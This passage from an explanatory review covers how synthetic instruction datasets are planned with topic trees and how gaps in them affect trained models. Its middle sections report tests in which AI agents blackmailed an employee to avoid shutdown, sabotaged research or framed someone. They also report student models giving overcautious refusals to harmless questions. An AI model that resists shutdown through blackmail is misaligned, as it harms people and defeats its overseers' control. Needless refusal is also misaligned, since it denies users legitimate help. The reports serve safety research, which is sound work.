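3. GPT-4 writes a syllabus for each subject, with 10 to 30 class sessions and about five key concepts in each session.
4. The program picks one or two sessions from a syllabus and up to five of their key concepts. A GPT model writes a homework question about them, and GPT-3.5 answers it.

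The result was 10 million questions with answers. If the average discipline has 150 subjects, there are about 19,000 subjects with roughly 530 questions each.

That many questions is still a small share of the concept selections one syllabus allows. A syllabus with 20 sessions of five concepts offers 31 selections within each session and 575 across each pair of sessions, or about 110,000 altogether. GLAN also never combines concepts from two syllabuses, so a question that needs both paediatric dosing and the law on selling medicines will appear only if one syllabus includes both.

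When the annotators removed a field, they also removed everything under it. Voting on whether to keep or remove GPT-4's suggestions couldn't identify disciplines that GPT-4 had left out. Li and colleagues point out that people can add entries by hand, and that this takes little extra computation because the program only has to generate data for the new entry. But someone has to notice that an entry is missing before they can add it.

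### Simula: several trees for each dataset

Simula, a system by Davidson and colleagues, builds new trees for every dataset. For a dataset of stories about cats, a model might propose varying the stories by type of cat, format and intended audience. A person or a model accepts or rejects each dimension. Simula then expands each accepted dimension into its own tree, level by level, to a depth the developer chooses. "Cat type" might lead to "domestic", then "shorthair", then "British shorthair".

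For each entry, the model receives the entries above and beside it and proposes several sets of children. In a separate request, the same model criticises the combined list and can add, remove, merge or edit entries. It can also write a plan for the next level, so that all branches divide in similar detail.

Repeated proposals help with entries that the model mentions only some of the time. If each proposal has a 60% chance of including "big wild cats", five independent proposals will all miss it with probability 0.4^5, or about 1%. Repetition won't help with an entry that the model never mentions. The critic might add it, but the critic is the same model and may well miss it too.

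To generate an item, Simula picks entries from several trees and has the model turn them into a request. For example, "house cat", "poem" and "travel enthusiast" become a request for an exciting haiku about a house cat's adventure. A missing tree therefore leaves a larger gap than a missing entry. If the model plans a medical dataset by topic, format and difficulty, nothing in the trees prompts it to vary how frightened the user is.

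### How one missing branch removes many leaves

A leaf gets into the tree only if every entry above it does. Suppose a complete tree would have four levels, and at each level the model lists 90% of the entries needed under the parents it already has. The tree then includes 90% of the needed entries at the first level, 81% at the second, 73% at the third and about 66% (0.9^4) at the fourth, so about a third of the leaves are missing. To include 95% of the leaves, the model would have to list about 98.7% of the entries at every level.

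Davidson and colleagues call this "progressive coverage loss". The missing leaves also come in clusters. If every entry should have ten children, a complete four-level tree has 10,000 leaves, and omitting one top-level entry removes 1,000 related ones. A tree without toxicology could lack drug overdoses, poisonous plants, snake bites and carbon monoxide.

Overlap between branches gives some protection. GLAN keeps duplicate subjects, so calculus appears under both physics and mathematics, and losing one branch would not remove it. An overdose in a toddler could appear under paediatrics, emergency medicine or toxicology. If each route has a 66% chance of surviving, independently of the others, at least one survives 96% of the time. If all three routes depend on the same top-level entry for medicine, the figure drops to 88%, because losing that entry removes all three.

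Some methods are designed to avoid overlap. In *TreeSynth*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) have a model write varied sample items and find one feature that divides them into separate groups. For mathematics problems, the feature might be the type of number, with integers and fractions as the first groups. The model then adds the missing groups, such as decimals and percentages, and repeats the process inside each group. *CircuitSynth* (2026) criticizes such trees for working poorly on items that belong in several groups.

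The TreeSynth paper also claims that its dataset "fully covers the data space". The method's evidence is the model's own list of missing groups. A list of number types may well be complete, but a list of reasons someone might ask about ibuprofen is much harder to finish. A developer could make any list complete by adding a group called "everything else", but the teacher would probably fill that group with its usual output.

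### Testing generated trees against expert ones

Davidson and colleagues tested Simula's trees against six made by experts. Three of the expert trees classify natural things, and three classify more debatable matters such as online harms. They measured completeness as the share of sound entries in the expert tree that have an equivalent in the generated one. As a baseline, they had the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, expand the tree by plain prompting, without examples.

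| Expert tree | Simula | Plain prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical elements | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Minerals | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Animal classes | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Risks of language models | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Online harmful content | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Logical fallacies | 0.73 | 0.46 |

Simula's procedure found more of the experts' entries than plain prompting did, averaging 0.74 on the three natural classifications and 0.78 on the other three, compared with 0.52 and 0.50. It still missed about a quarter of the expert entries on average, including a quarter of those on harmful content. Its results ranged from nearly perfect to less than half, and a developer in a field without an expert tree cannot know which to expect.

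Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that models from the same family generated the trees and judged them. If the judge accepted loose matches, the true completeness is lower than the measured completeness. But the researchers suspect that the scores are too low, because they didn't adapt their prompts to each tree.

For the three debatable subjects, Simula also added 94 sound new entries for every 100 in the expert tree. Davidson and colleagues aren't worried about having too many, since a developer can always use a shallower tree. That is reasonable if the extra entries are useful, but every unnecessary leaf takes up part of the generation budget, and in the mineral tree the judge rejected about two thirds of Simula's entries as wrong or redundant.

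A bloated tree can therefore score well on completeness. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain* (2026) compares two automatic methods with human trees in software engineering. One method, TnT-LLM, averaged 0.87 to 0.90 for recovering the human headings, depending on the underlying model, but one of its trees had 3.3 times as many entries as the human version. The other, CLIMB, scored 0.77 to 0.85, but its tree in that case was much closer in size to the human one.

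### Shallow and deep trees

A deeper tree gives the teacher more specific directions but creates more chances to lose a branch. Davidson and colleagues tested whether the extra detail helps by comparing a shallow version, which used only the top-level entries of each tree, with a deep version, which used entries from all levels. They generated up to 512,000 items for each of several exams and trained a small student, Gemma 3 4B, ten times in each setting.

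Depth alone had mixed results. The deep version did no better than the shallow one on LEXam, a set of law exam questions, and on GSM8K it improved slightly less as data was added. When Simula also wrote varied requests for each combination of entries and made half of them harder, the deep version did better on every dataset. One plausible explanation is that a narrow entry yields near-identical questions unless something else varies them.

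All versions used the same trees, so a branch missing from one was missing from all. The experiment shows that detail can be useful, but it doesn't measure the harm from a missing branch.

Models tend to write shallower trees than experts. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests how AI systems organise research papers into categories. The models' trees averaged about 3.2 levels and 3.16 children per entry, while the experts' trees averaged 4.86 levels and 2.52 children. Limiting the number of categories didn't make the models' trees any deeper. If models plan training data in the same way, they will tend to stop at broad headings and leave the teacher model to choose the cases within each one, where it can fall back on its usual output.

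### What a syllabus leaves out

A topic tree can include every relevant subject and still leave out most of a situation. GLAN's 126 disciplines include paediatrics, emergency medicine and medical toxicology, so a toddler's ibuprofen overdose could come up under any of the three. But it would appear as a homework question, perhaps like this invented one: "A child weighing 12 kg has swallowed six 200 mg ibuprofen tablets. Calculate the dose per kilogram." The student model can learn from this that the answer is 100 mg per kilogram, but not how to respond to a panicking parent who hasn't mentioned the child's weight or counted the tablets.

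Li and colleagues acknowledge that GLAN produces mostly question-and-answer pairs, and they name multi-turn conversations and long documents as the next step. Its list of disciplines follows what people study or train for, so parenting, friendship and household repairs have no entry of their own, though a subject under psychology or education may touch on some of them.

The way a tree divides topics also determines how much data each topic gets. About 30 of GLAN's disciplines concern medicine and health, while law has a single entry, as do urology and the tobacco industry. If each discipline yields a similar number of questions, the dataset will contain about 30 times as much medicine as law, whether or not users need that much.

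GLAN's exam results may look like the effect of a gap. Li and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the data and compared it with the untrained base model on four groups of MMLU subjects:

| Subjects | Base model | After GLAN training |
|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 52.0 | 60.1 |
| Humanities | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Social sciences | 73.3 | 71.8 |
| Other | 70.1 | 68.6 |

The humanities are well represented in the tree, with 20 of the 126 disciplines, compared with five natural sciences and four formal ones such as mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that the style of the answers hurt the trained model's results in the humanities. GPT-3.5 usually reasons step by step, and the trained model learned to do the same. This helps with a physics problem but may introduce errors when a question mainly requires remembering a fact. The scoring method may also have contributed. The trained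 model wrote out its answers, whereas Li and colleagues say that earlier models were mostly scored on the probability they gave each option.

A student model can do poorly even in a subject that has its own leaf in the tree. Li and colleagues wrote 50 test questions for each discipline and had GPT-4 compare the GLAN student's answers with those of three other models, Orca 2, Mistral Instruct and WizardLM. The student lost to all three in American history, divinity and radiology. Fifty questions make a small test, but these disciplines were in the tree, so a missing branch at that level can't explain the losses.

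Later designs include the form of interaction in the tree. *Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks for AI agents that work with a user on shared files. Its taxonomy has six dimensions, including subject, user requirements, task difficulty and safety. A simulated user can interrupt the agent, correct it or replace a source table halfway through. About a third of the recorded sessions had more than one user message.

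Zou and colleagues trained one 27-billion-parameter student on single-message sessions alone and another on both single-message and multi-turn sessions. The second scored 72.5 on ClawMark, a multi-turn test with changing files, compared with 69.3 for the first. On another multi-turn test, the second student's average score was only slightly higher (84.4 versus 84.0), and its pass rate was lower (81.6% versus 83.3%). The second student also had more training data, so its gain on ClawMark may not come entirely from the longer conversations.

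### Combinations of skills

A dataset can cover every leaf of a topic tree and still lack tasks that combine several leaves. In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that training data contains many examples of single skills but few of most combinations. Their method, STEPS, searches for useful combinations and has a model write tasks for them.

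STEPS builds its tree from the bottom up. It labels existing instructions with the skills they require, counts how often each pair of skills occurs together, and repeatedly merges the most strongly linked groups until they form one tree. To make a combination, it starts with one skill and adds others that bring in the most new structure, searching nearby branches before more distant ones to keep the combination sensible.

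Wei and colleagues compared 4,000 STEPS examples with 4,000 from Instruct-SkillMix, which pairs skills at random, and with Alpaca's 52,000. The table shows scores on WildBench, a test based on difficult requests from real users.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B base model | Llama-3-8B chat model |
|---|---|---|
| None | −25.7 | 34.2 |
| Alpaca | −6.1 | 5.0 |
| Instruct-SkillMix | 19.7 | 30.8 |
| STEPS | 23.0 | 36.3 |

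Training on thirteen times as much Alpaca data gave far worse results than training on either set of combinations. Alpaca's answers are also older and shorter, so the lack of combined skills isn't the only possible cause. The comparison between STEPS and random pairing is fairer because the two sets are the same size, and STEPS did modestly better. On the chat version of another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, STEPS barely changed the score (from 45.4 to 45.7), while random pairing lowered it to 39.6.

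In a separate experiment, a model trained on 4,000 single-skill instructions scored −22.8. Adding 500 examples that each combined two skills raised the score to 23.9. This increase probably has more than one cause. STEPS has a model write new solutions as well as new instructions, and a better style of answer could raise the score even without new combinations. A mixture of examples with one to six skills did best, at 31.5.

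More unusual combinations of skills weren't always better. When Wei and colleagues let STEPS choose skills from anywhere in the tree, the Qwen chat model's score fell from 45.4 to 35.1, which they attributed to incoherent tasks. Restricting the choice to nearby branches avoids many such tasks, but it may also exclude unusual combinations that real users need, such as calming a parent while working out a dose. And because the tree is built from existing instructions, a skill that never appears in them can't appear in any combination.

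### People, models and documents

People who write a topic tree by hand can include rare topics because they matter. A poison centre's staff, for example, would be unlikely to leave out overdoses. But writing a detailed tree this way is slow and, as with seed tasks, a small team will miss any topic that none of its members thinks of.

Models write large trees cheaply and, as Simula's results show, add sound entries that experts left out. They are also useful for extending a tree that people have started. In an experiment in *ReLTEx* (2026), models expanded trees with some entries hidden. The models often recovered the hidden entries or came close, and human raters judged most of the additions to be in the right place. However, the raters looked only at additions below the top of the tree, under parents that still had at least one visible child, so the ratings don't show whether a model would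 find a missing top-level branch, the most damaging kind of loss.

Documents can supply details that neither people nor models would think to list. Alongside their taxonomy, Zou and colleagues generate tasks directly from financial reports, legal documents and code repositories. They say these contain dependencies that are "difficult to anticipate from labels alone", such as a figure in one file that has to match a figure in another. But documents only record what people write down and share. A collection of medical textbooks contains a lot about ibuprofen but few of the questions parents type about it at night.

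*Beyond Rephrasing* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines all three sources. Its data is used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning, but the approach could also work for instructions. The top three levels of its tree come from China's national classification of disciplines, which has 2,730 entries at the third level. A model adds 12,657 narrower disciplines. For each discipline, the program retrieves documents and groups them by theme, and a model plans textbooks from the groups.

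To test what the documents contributed, Tao and colleagues compared these plans with plans made from the discipline's name alone. An AI judge rated books written from the document-based plans higher for structure (9.35 vs. 8.91 out of ten) and for suiting their audience (9.21 vs. 8.62). These ratings measure quality, so they don't show whether the documents added topics the model would have missed.

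This division of labour leaves fewer gaps because the top levels have few entries, so people can check them thoroughly, and a missing entry there removes the most leaves. If the model misses 10% of the needed entries at each of four levels, the tree has 66% of the leaves it needs, compared with 81% if people make the top two levels complete.

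## What a gap does to the trained model

A student model can do well even if the tree behind its data lacks a third of its leaves, provided it can work out the missing cases from the ones it has seen. The argument that gaps cause bad behaviour assumes that it can't:

1. A situation is missing from the training data.
2. What the student learned from other situations doesn't carry over to this one, so it behaves there much as it did before the training.
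3. That behaviour is bad.

Step 2 is the weak step, because instruction tuning caught on by improving models at tasks missing from their training data. Developers have to rely on this effect because, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teaching Claude Why*, nobody can list every scenario in which a model might misbehave and train on them all.

In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) defend something close to step 2 for AI agents. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds it information and turns its text into actions. The two argue that most safety training still rewards short text answers to short text prompts. An agent has far more information to process and far more possible actions, works over many steps, and often has a memory and a plan. In one of their examples,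 a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will retire it tomorrow and must say whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to notice the planned update, unprompted, in an email among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy.

They cite findings that models which refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents. They also cite a study in which standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They call this evidence preliminary, and it does not show whether better chat data would have improved behavior in agentic tasks.

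### Harmful requests missing from Alpaca

In the clearest test of a gap in Self-Instruct-style data, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, 2023) trained LLaMA 7B on 20,000 instructions from a cleaned copy of Alpaca, which has few examples of how to handle a harmful request. They read the trained model's replies to 50 malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe. LAB's rules against harmful content would produce the same gap in handling harmful requests, but by design.

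They then added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers, mostly refusals. The requests came from a collection that people had written to provoke bad answers from a model. Harmfulness scores began to fall with the first 100 examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, about 2% to 5% of the training data. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the student scored 77.2% without the safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

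The gap mattered because the data had no examples showing when to refuse. The student had seen thousands of requests where the right response was to help, and it generalised from them to helping with crimes. Bianchi and colleagues argue that the better a model gets at following instructions, the easier it is to make it produce harmful content. On this account, step 2 is wrong about the mechanism, because the student did generalise.

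The opposite problem appeared when Bianchi and colleagues added too many refusals. They tested the students on 50 safe prompts from XSTest, harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The student trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious replies to more than half of them. They suspect that filling one gap had exposed another, because the data now had plenty of refusals but too few harmless questions with violent-sounding words.

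The grammar of the training requests also mattered. Some student models were trained on harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and others on the same requests phrased as commands, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The models trained on questions complied with harmful commands more often. An even mix of the two worked about as well as commands alone.

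Step 3 failed in one case, because a situation missing from the training data does no harm if the student already handles it well. A student trained without any safety data usually gave a safe answer to questions that began "Do you think that" and continued with a hateful claim, even when it would obey a command to argue for that claim.

The models were small by present standards, and the tests were also small. But the student models differed only in the safety examples they were trained on, so this is good evidence that the gap caused much of the harm.

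### Chat training and agents

Anthropic's more recent case doesn't involve Self-Instruct. In 2025 its researchers published Agentic Misalignment, a set of fictional dilemmas for AI agents. In one, the agent reads a company's email, learns that an employee is about to shut it down, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Models from several developers, including Claude 4, blackmailed him.

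Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, some other part of training had encouraged it, or safety training had a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. The great majority of Claude 4's training to be helpful, honest and harmless had used ordinary chats without agentic tool use.

To fill the gap, the researchers generated thousands of dilemmas built like the test, kept the transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They also tried a dataset in which the user, not the model, faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice in an ordinary chat. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved, averaged over tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

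| Added training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
| The same method with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of answers | 19% |

(The post's introduction puts the advice result at zero, but it later describes the fall from 19% as 19-fold, which gives 1%.)

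Covering the test situation in the training data was neither sufficient nor necessary to greatly reduce the misbehaviour. Thousands of near copies of the test removed only about a third of it, while the advice chats removed almost all of it, though they never put the model in the agent's position. The successful datasets had high-quality answers in common. The researchers generated the reasoned answers with instructions about ethics and honesty in the prompt, then deleted those instructions before training. For the advice chats, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes Claude's values, and the advice data barely helped without this rewriting.

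The model trained on the advice data also scored better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on near copies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included near copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from the test, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near copies. The two models differ in other ways, but a developer who fills exactly the gap that a test has revealed clearly risks losing the test as a warning while leaving most of the problem in place.

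A smaller experiment changed the form of the training prompts but not the requests. The original reinforcement learning prompts contained a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt, usually with no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or a short one. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present. Mixing these prompts into training made the model improve faster on the agent tests. Kutasov and colleagues describe the effect as substantial in the post's introduction, but as small but significant in the section on the experiment. Because the system prompts also changed, we can't tell how much the tool definitions contributed.

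None of this proves that a gap caused the original failures, because a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem. Kutasov and colleagues argue against the other explanations by showing that alignment kept improving during further reinforcement learning. However, that run used only training environments aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether training on other tasks, such as programming, had encouraged the behaviour.

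They have better evidence for what the model does in situations its safety training doesn't cover. They think it falls back on pretraining, where many stories about AI end badly, and treats the test as the start of one. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. In another experiment, training on a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results support the second half of step 2, and also mean a developer can make a gap less dangerous without filling it, by improving what the model falls back on.

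### Training on described dilemmas

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a student can bridge the gap between chat and agents. Qwen3.6-27B wrote its own training prompts, answered them and judged the answers. As in Self-Instruct, teacher and student were the same model, but the model worked from a list of 12 domains, three sources of danger and a written specification of good behaviour instead of human-written seed tasks.

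Each of the 14,274 training prompts describes a dilemma in a single message and asks what the model would do. The prompts come in pairs that differ in one important fact. In one pair, an AI research assistant runs faster if it keeps old data in its working memory. The project lead has said it may keep the data in one version, but has approved only a single analysis in the other. The right answer depends on that difference, so the model can't learn to always refuse or always help.

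On Agentic Misalignment, training on these prompts reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 79.1% to 3.8%. The scenarios here were blackmail, leaking secrets and letting someone die, so the figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's. The test gives the model an email account, which nothing in the training did. The model also didn't become more prone to excessive caution, refusing 0.8% of XSTest's safe prompts after training, compared with 1.2% before.

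To see what the elaborate prompts contributed, the researchers had the same model write 14,976 plainer prompts from the same domains and sources of danger. The table compares several ways of training on the two sets. AgentHarm measures how far an agent carries out harmful requests, and lower scores are better in both columns.

| Prompts and training | Agentic Misalignment | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|
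| No added training | 79.1 | 22.6 |
| SIGMA prompts, training on selected answers | 3.8 | 14.8 |
| Plain prompts, answers that reason from the specification | 11.6 | 15.5 |
| Plain prompts, answers criticised and revised | 35.3 | 26.0 |
| SIGMA prompts, reinforcement learning, specification reward only | 16.0 | 26.7 |
| Plain prompts, reinforcement learning, specification reward only | 25.1 | 16.4 |

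The plain prompts achieved about nine tenths of SIGMA's reduction on Agentic Misalignment, and on AgentHarm the difference between 15.5 and 14.8 is well within the margin of error. The remaining difference may not be due to the prompts, because the model wrote only one answer to each plain prompt. For SIGMA, it wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a program kept the one that best met a checklist written for that prompt.

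The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the prompts, because both runs used the same reward. The model trained on SIGMA's prompts did better on Agentic Misalignment but much worse on AgentHarm, where it was more willing to carry out harmful requests than it had been without any training. Changing only the answers to the plain prompts made a larger difference on Agentic Misalignment (11.6 against 35.3) than changing the prompts did, which fits Anthropic's results.

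One of the three sources of danger on the list was a "misaligned model" tempted to protect itself or avoid oversight, which is very close to what Agentic Misalignment tests. The training data therefore covered this kind of dilemma and lacked only its agentic form. SIGMA shows that a student can apply what it learned from described dilemmas to one it has to act in, but not that it can handle a kind of dilemma missing from the list.

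Turning off the student's reasoning before it answered raised its rate on Agentic Misalignment from 3.8% to 38.4%, still well below the untrained model's 84.0% in the same condition. Reasoning would help with this kind of gap because it gives the model a chance to recognise a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, a possibility that Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues leave for future work.

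### Why safe behaviour may transfer badly

Performing a new task safely is different from carrying a lesson into a new format. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that safety on new tasks is inherently hard to achieve, however good the training, because small changes in a task can require large changes in safe behaviour. For example, someone who asks about taking ibuprofen for sore knees needs very different safety advice if they are on warfarin, although the rest of the answer is the same.

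They prove a version of this for a simple mathematical system that an agent has to steer. The Lipschitz constant of a function, Lip, is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. Here the input is the task and the output is the best way to steer. A safe controller also has to cope with the worst possible disturbances. Under certain conditions,

Lip(safe) ≥ *α*³ / [‖*A*‖ (2 + 4‖*B*‖²‖*R*⁻¹‖)] × Lip(unsafe).

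*A* describes how much of the system's state persists from one step to the next, *B* how strongly the controls act, and *R* how heavily their use is penalized. The factor *α* is at most 1 and depends on how well the three are aligned. In one dimension, with *B* and *R* equal to 1, *α* is 1 and the multiplier is 1/(6*A*). If *A* is 0.05, safe steering is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task. If *A* is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.83, so the theorem doesn't establish which is more sensitive, though safe steering was always more sensitive in simulations.

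A steep function is usually harder to learn from examples, because nearby examples give less information about the cases between them. Slutzky and colleagues tested this with a language model that operates customer-management software. The student was Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and the teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without safety requirements. With the requirements, the teacher would, for instance, warn the user about an invalid email address before continuing. The training data came from task templates, not a Self-Instruct-style pipeline.

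| Teacher | Imitation error, tasks seen in training | Imitation error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety requirements | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| With safety requirements | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The student copied both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, its error rose by 7% with the ordinary teacher and by 57% with the safe teacher. If this holds more widely, a missing task reduces safety more than competence, and a student that performs an unfamiliar task smoothly may still leave out the precautions.

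Slutzky and colleagues' experiment measured the student's distance from the teacher rather than harm, and it covered only learning by imitation. SIGMA's student was 27 times larger and could reason before acting, so it may have been better able to work out what a new case required. The two results are compatible regardless, because SIGMA used the same kinds of dilemma in a different form, whereas Slutzky and colleagues changed the tasks.

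### How variety helps

Other researchers have measured generalisation in artificial tasks, where they control what the training data leaves out. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained models to rewrite strings of letters. Each instruction was a rule, such as changing every "ab" to "xyz", and the models were tested on rules they had never seen. The variety of rules in training determined whether a model could follow new ones, even when it had seen very few examples of each training rule.

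*Only-IF* (2024) found that, with the training set fixed at one million examples, models followed unseen rules well once the set contained more than about 1,000 different rules. In a variant where most examples contained nothing for the rule to change, about 400 were enough. Below the threshold, adding more examples of the same rules did not make up for having too few rules.

The rewriting rules are all one kind of task, whereas real instruction data often lacks whole kinds of task. Self-Instruct's 52,445 instructions may therefore not be enough, even though they are sufficient by that count. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) reports that the variety of meaning in the instructions matters as well as their number, and that adding instructions unrelated to code improved code generation.

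*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) separates the number of training tasks from their range more cleanly. It trained 480 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sets of between 4 and 2,048 tasks taken from ranges of different widths. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow range handled new tasks inside that range but not outside it, while those trained on many tasks from a wide range handled both. A few tasks scattered over a wide range weren't enough even for new tasks within it. This matches the worry that pipelines producing thousands of variations on familiar requests fill in the range of tasks without widening it.

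Results from realistic training support the same conclusion but are less decisive. Du and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on subsets of 20,000 instructions each and found that scores on two chat tests rose as the instructions covered more of their map. This is a correlation, and the subsets may have differed in other ways. *Forge* (2026) reports that training on ten optimisation tasks instead of three raised the average score on other kinds of test from 53.0 to 53.6, and describes the comparison as striking. The ten-task training had less data for each task, but a gain of 0.6 points is still tiny.

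Transfer can be uneven even within a single skill. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) trained models to obey constraints that a program can check, leaving out one category at a time. Omitting constraints on letter case or format barely affected accuracy on IFEval, the standard test, while omitting those on length or required keywords lowered it most. Only testing the trained model can show which gaps matter, since they all look alike on a list.

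### Which gaps students have bridged

Student models have generalized best across gaps in form. They have generalized from described dilemmas to dilemmas in which they must act, from giving advice to following it, and from familiar rules to new rules of the same kind. In each case, the training data contained the idea the student needed. For the dilemmas, good reasons in the training answers mattered at least as much as how closely the training data matched the test. Some gaps in form are harder, such as the one found in 2023 between harmful questions and harmful commands.

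Student models have done worse when the data lacked practice in a skill. Magpie's data had too few reasoning problems, which hurt its student at mathematics, and adding more recovered much of the loss. Students have also generalized poorly where a small change in the situation reverses the right response. Alpaca's student complied with most harmful requests, while the one given 2,000 safety examples was overcautious about more than half of the harmless questions that sounded dangerous. The customer-software agent copied its safe teacher much less closely on new tasks than on familiar ones. SIGMA's paired prompts address this problem by showing the student cases on both sides of such a change.

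By this reasoning, a capable student model might well cope with the frightened parent's message being in Polish or spread over several turns, even if its training data had no Polish and no multi-turn conversations. It is less safe to assume that a student trained on calm questions about doses will recognise that this parent needs a poison centre now. None of these experiments tested this prediction.

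Of the safety experiments, only the Alpaca one studied a gap in Self-Instruct-style data, and it used student models from 2023 with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A modern student that reasons before it answers may generalize across more of these gaps. But the Alpaca models failed because they learned to comply too broadly, and a more capable student won't necessarily infer an exception that never appears in its training data.

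## How gaps are found

A developer has to notice that an exception is missing from the training data before adding it. The simplest checks use only the dataset, while others compare it with a list of topics or with real requests.

### Counting words and measuring distance

Wang and colleagues charted common verbs and their objects in the Self-Instruct data, and the top entries make up 14% of the dataset. The chart shows what GPT-3 wrote often, but it can't show which requests GPT-3 never wrote. It also leaves out about half of the instructions, because the parser found no verb with a direct object in them. "Is this cancer?" would be missing from the chart even if the dataset contained it a thousand times. Xu and colleagues drew the same kind of chart for Magpie and took it as a sign of diverse topic coverage, but a list of common phrases is not enough evidence for that.

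Counting different words can also miss gaps. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) compares vocabulary variety in seven datasets of human requests and eight synthetic ones. The human sets score between 58 and 87, and the synthetic ones between 53 and 77. Alpaca scores 64, higher than the 60 for LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a million real conversations with chatbots. Yet Alpaca excludes languages other than English, long documents and follow-up messages, all of which occur in the log.

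Embeddings let us compare texts by meaning instead of by words. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The distance between two texts is usually 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is 0 for the same direction and 1 for a right angle. The two requests for a vegan dinner that shared no words should be close together on this measure. Davidson and colleagues average the distance over all pairs in a sample of 1,000 items to measure variety across the dataset, and within groups of ten nearest neighbours to measure variety within a subject.

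A higher average distance doesn't always mean better coverage. Suppose half of a dataset is about medicine and half is about law, and the two subjects lie at right angles. Half of all pairs then have a distance of 0 and half have a distance of 1, so the average is 0.5. If the developer adds material on medical law, halfway between the two subjects and equal in amount to each, the dataset covers more but the average falls to 0.35. Davidson and colleagues call these distances coarse and point out that developers can't act on them.

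Two-dimensional maps of embeddings are easier to read, but the gaps they show depend on which datasets are plotted. Xu and colleagues compared Magpie only with other synthetic datasets, so a subject missing from all of them would not show up as a gap on their map.

### Labelling each item

Labels give people a list to read, which is easier to interpret than a plot of points. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to tag the intentions behind each request in a large collection of public instruction datasets. ChatGPT had no fixed list of tags to choose from and produced more than 100,000 different ones. The researchers dropped tags that occurred fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541, then merged variants such as "information request" and "request for information", which left 6,587.

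They measured each dataset's "diversity" as the share of all these tags that it contained. This is closer to coverage, because it compares the dataset with a list. They also calculated how many of one dataset's tags appeared in another. A developer can use this comparison to name specific gaps by listing the tags that occur in ShareGPT's real conversations but not in a synthetic set.

Tag coverage seems to affect how well the student model performs. Lu and colleagues trained student models on sets of 6,000 items with the same average number of tags per item but different tag coverage. MT-Bench scores rose with coverage, though they changed little between 50% and 90%. The researchers suggest that some tags matter less than others because they overlap in meaning.

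A small subset of a dataset can get a perfect score for tag coverage. Lu and colleagues pooled four datasets with 306,044 items and selected 6,000 that together contained every tag in the pool. The other 98% added no new tags, although a student may need many examples of a difficult task. The tags are also rather broad. According to *From Tags to Trees* (2026), taggers like InsTag mostly capture general intentions and struggle with specific people or things, contexts and constraints. The frightened parent's message might be tagged "medical advice" and "dosage", but a pharmacology exercise could get the same tags.

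Discarding tags that occur fewer than 20 times also hides some gaps. Many of the discarded tags were probably odd names for common intentions, but a subject that came up 19 times in the whole collection was dropped too, so nobody would count its absence from a dataset as a gap.

### Placing items on a tree

A taxonomy can keep a rare subject on the list even if no item mentions it. To check a dataset against a tree, Davidson and colleagues give a model the whole tree and have it link each item to the most relevant entry. They then calculate Level Ratio Coverage for each level *ℓ* of the tree:

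LRC(*ℓ*) = entries at level *ℓ* with at least one item ÷ all entries at level *ℓ*.

In an invented example of a dataset about medicines, an item linked to a narrow entry also counts for the broader entries above it.

| Level | Example of an entry | Entries in the tree | Entries with an item | Level Ratio Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
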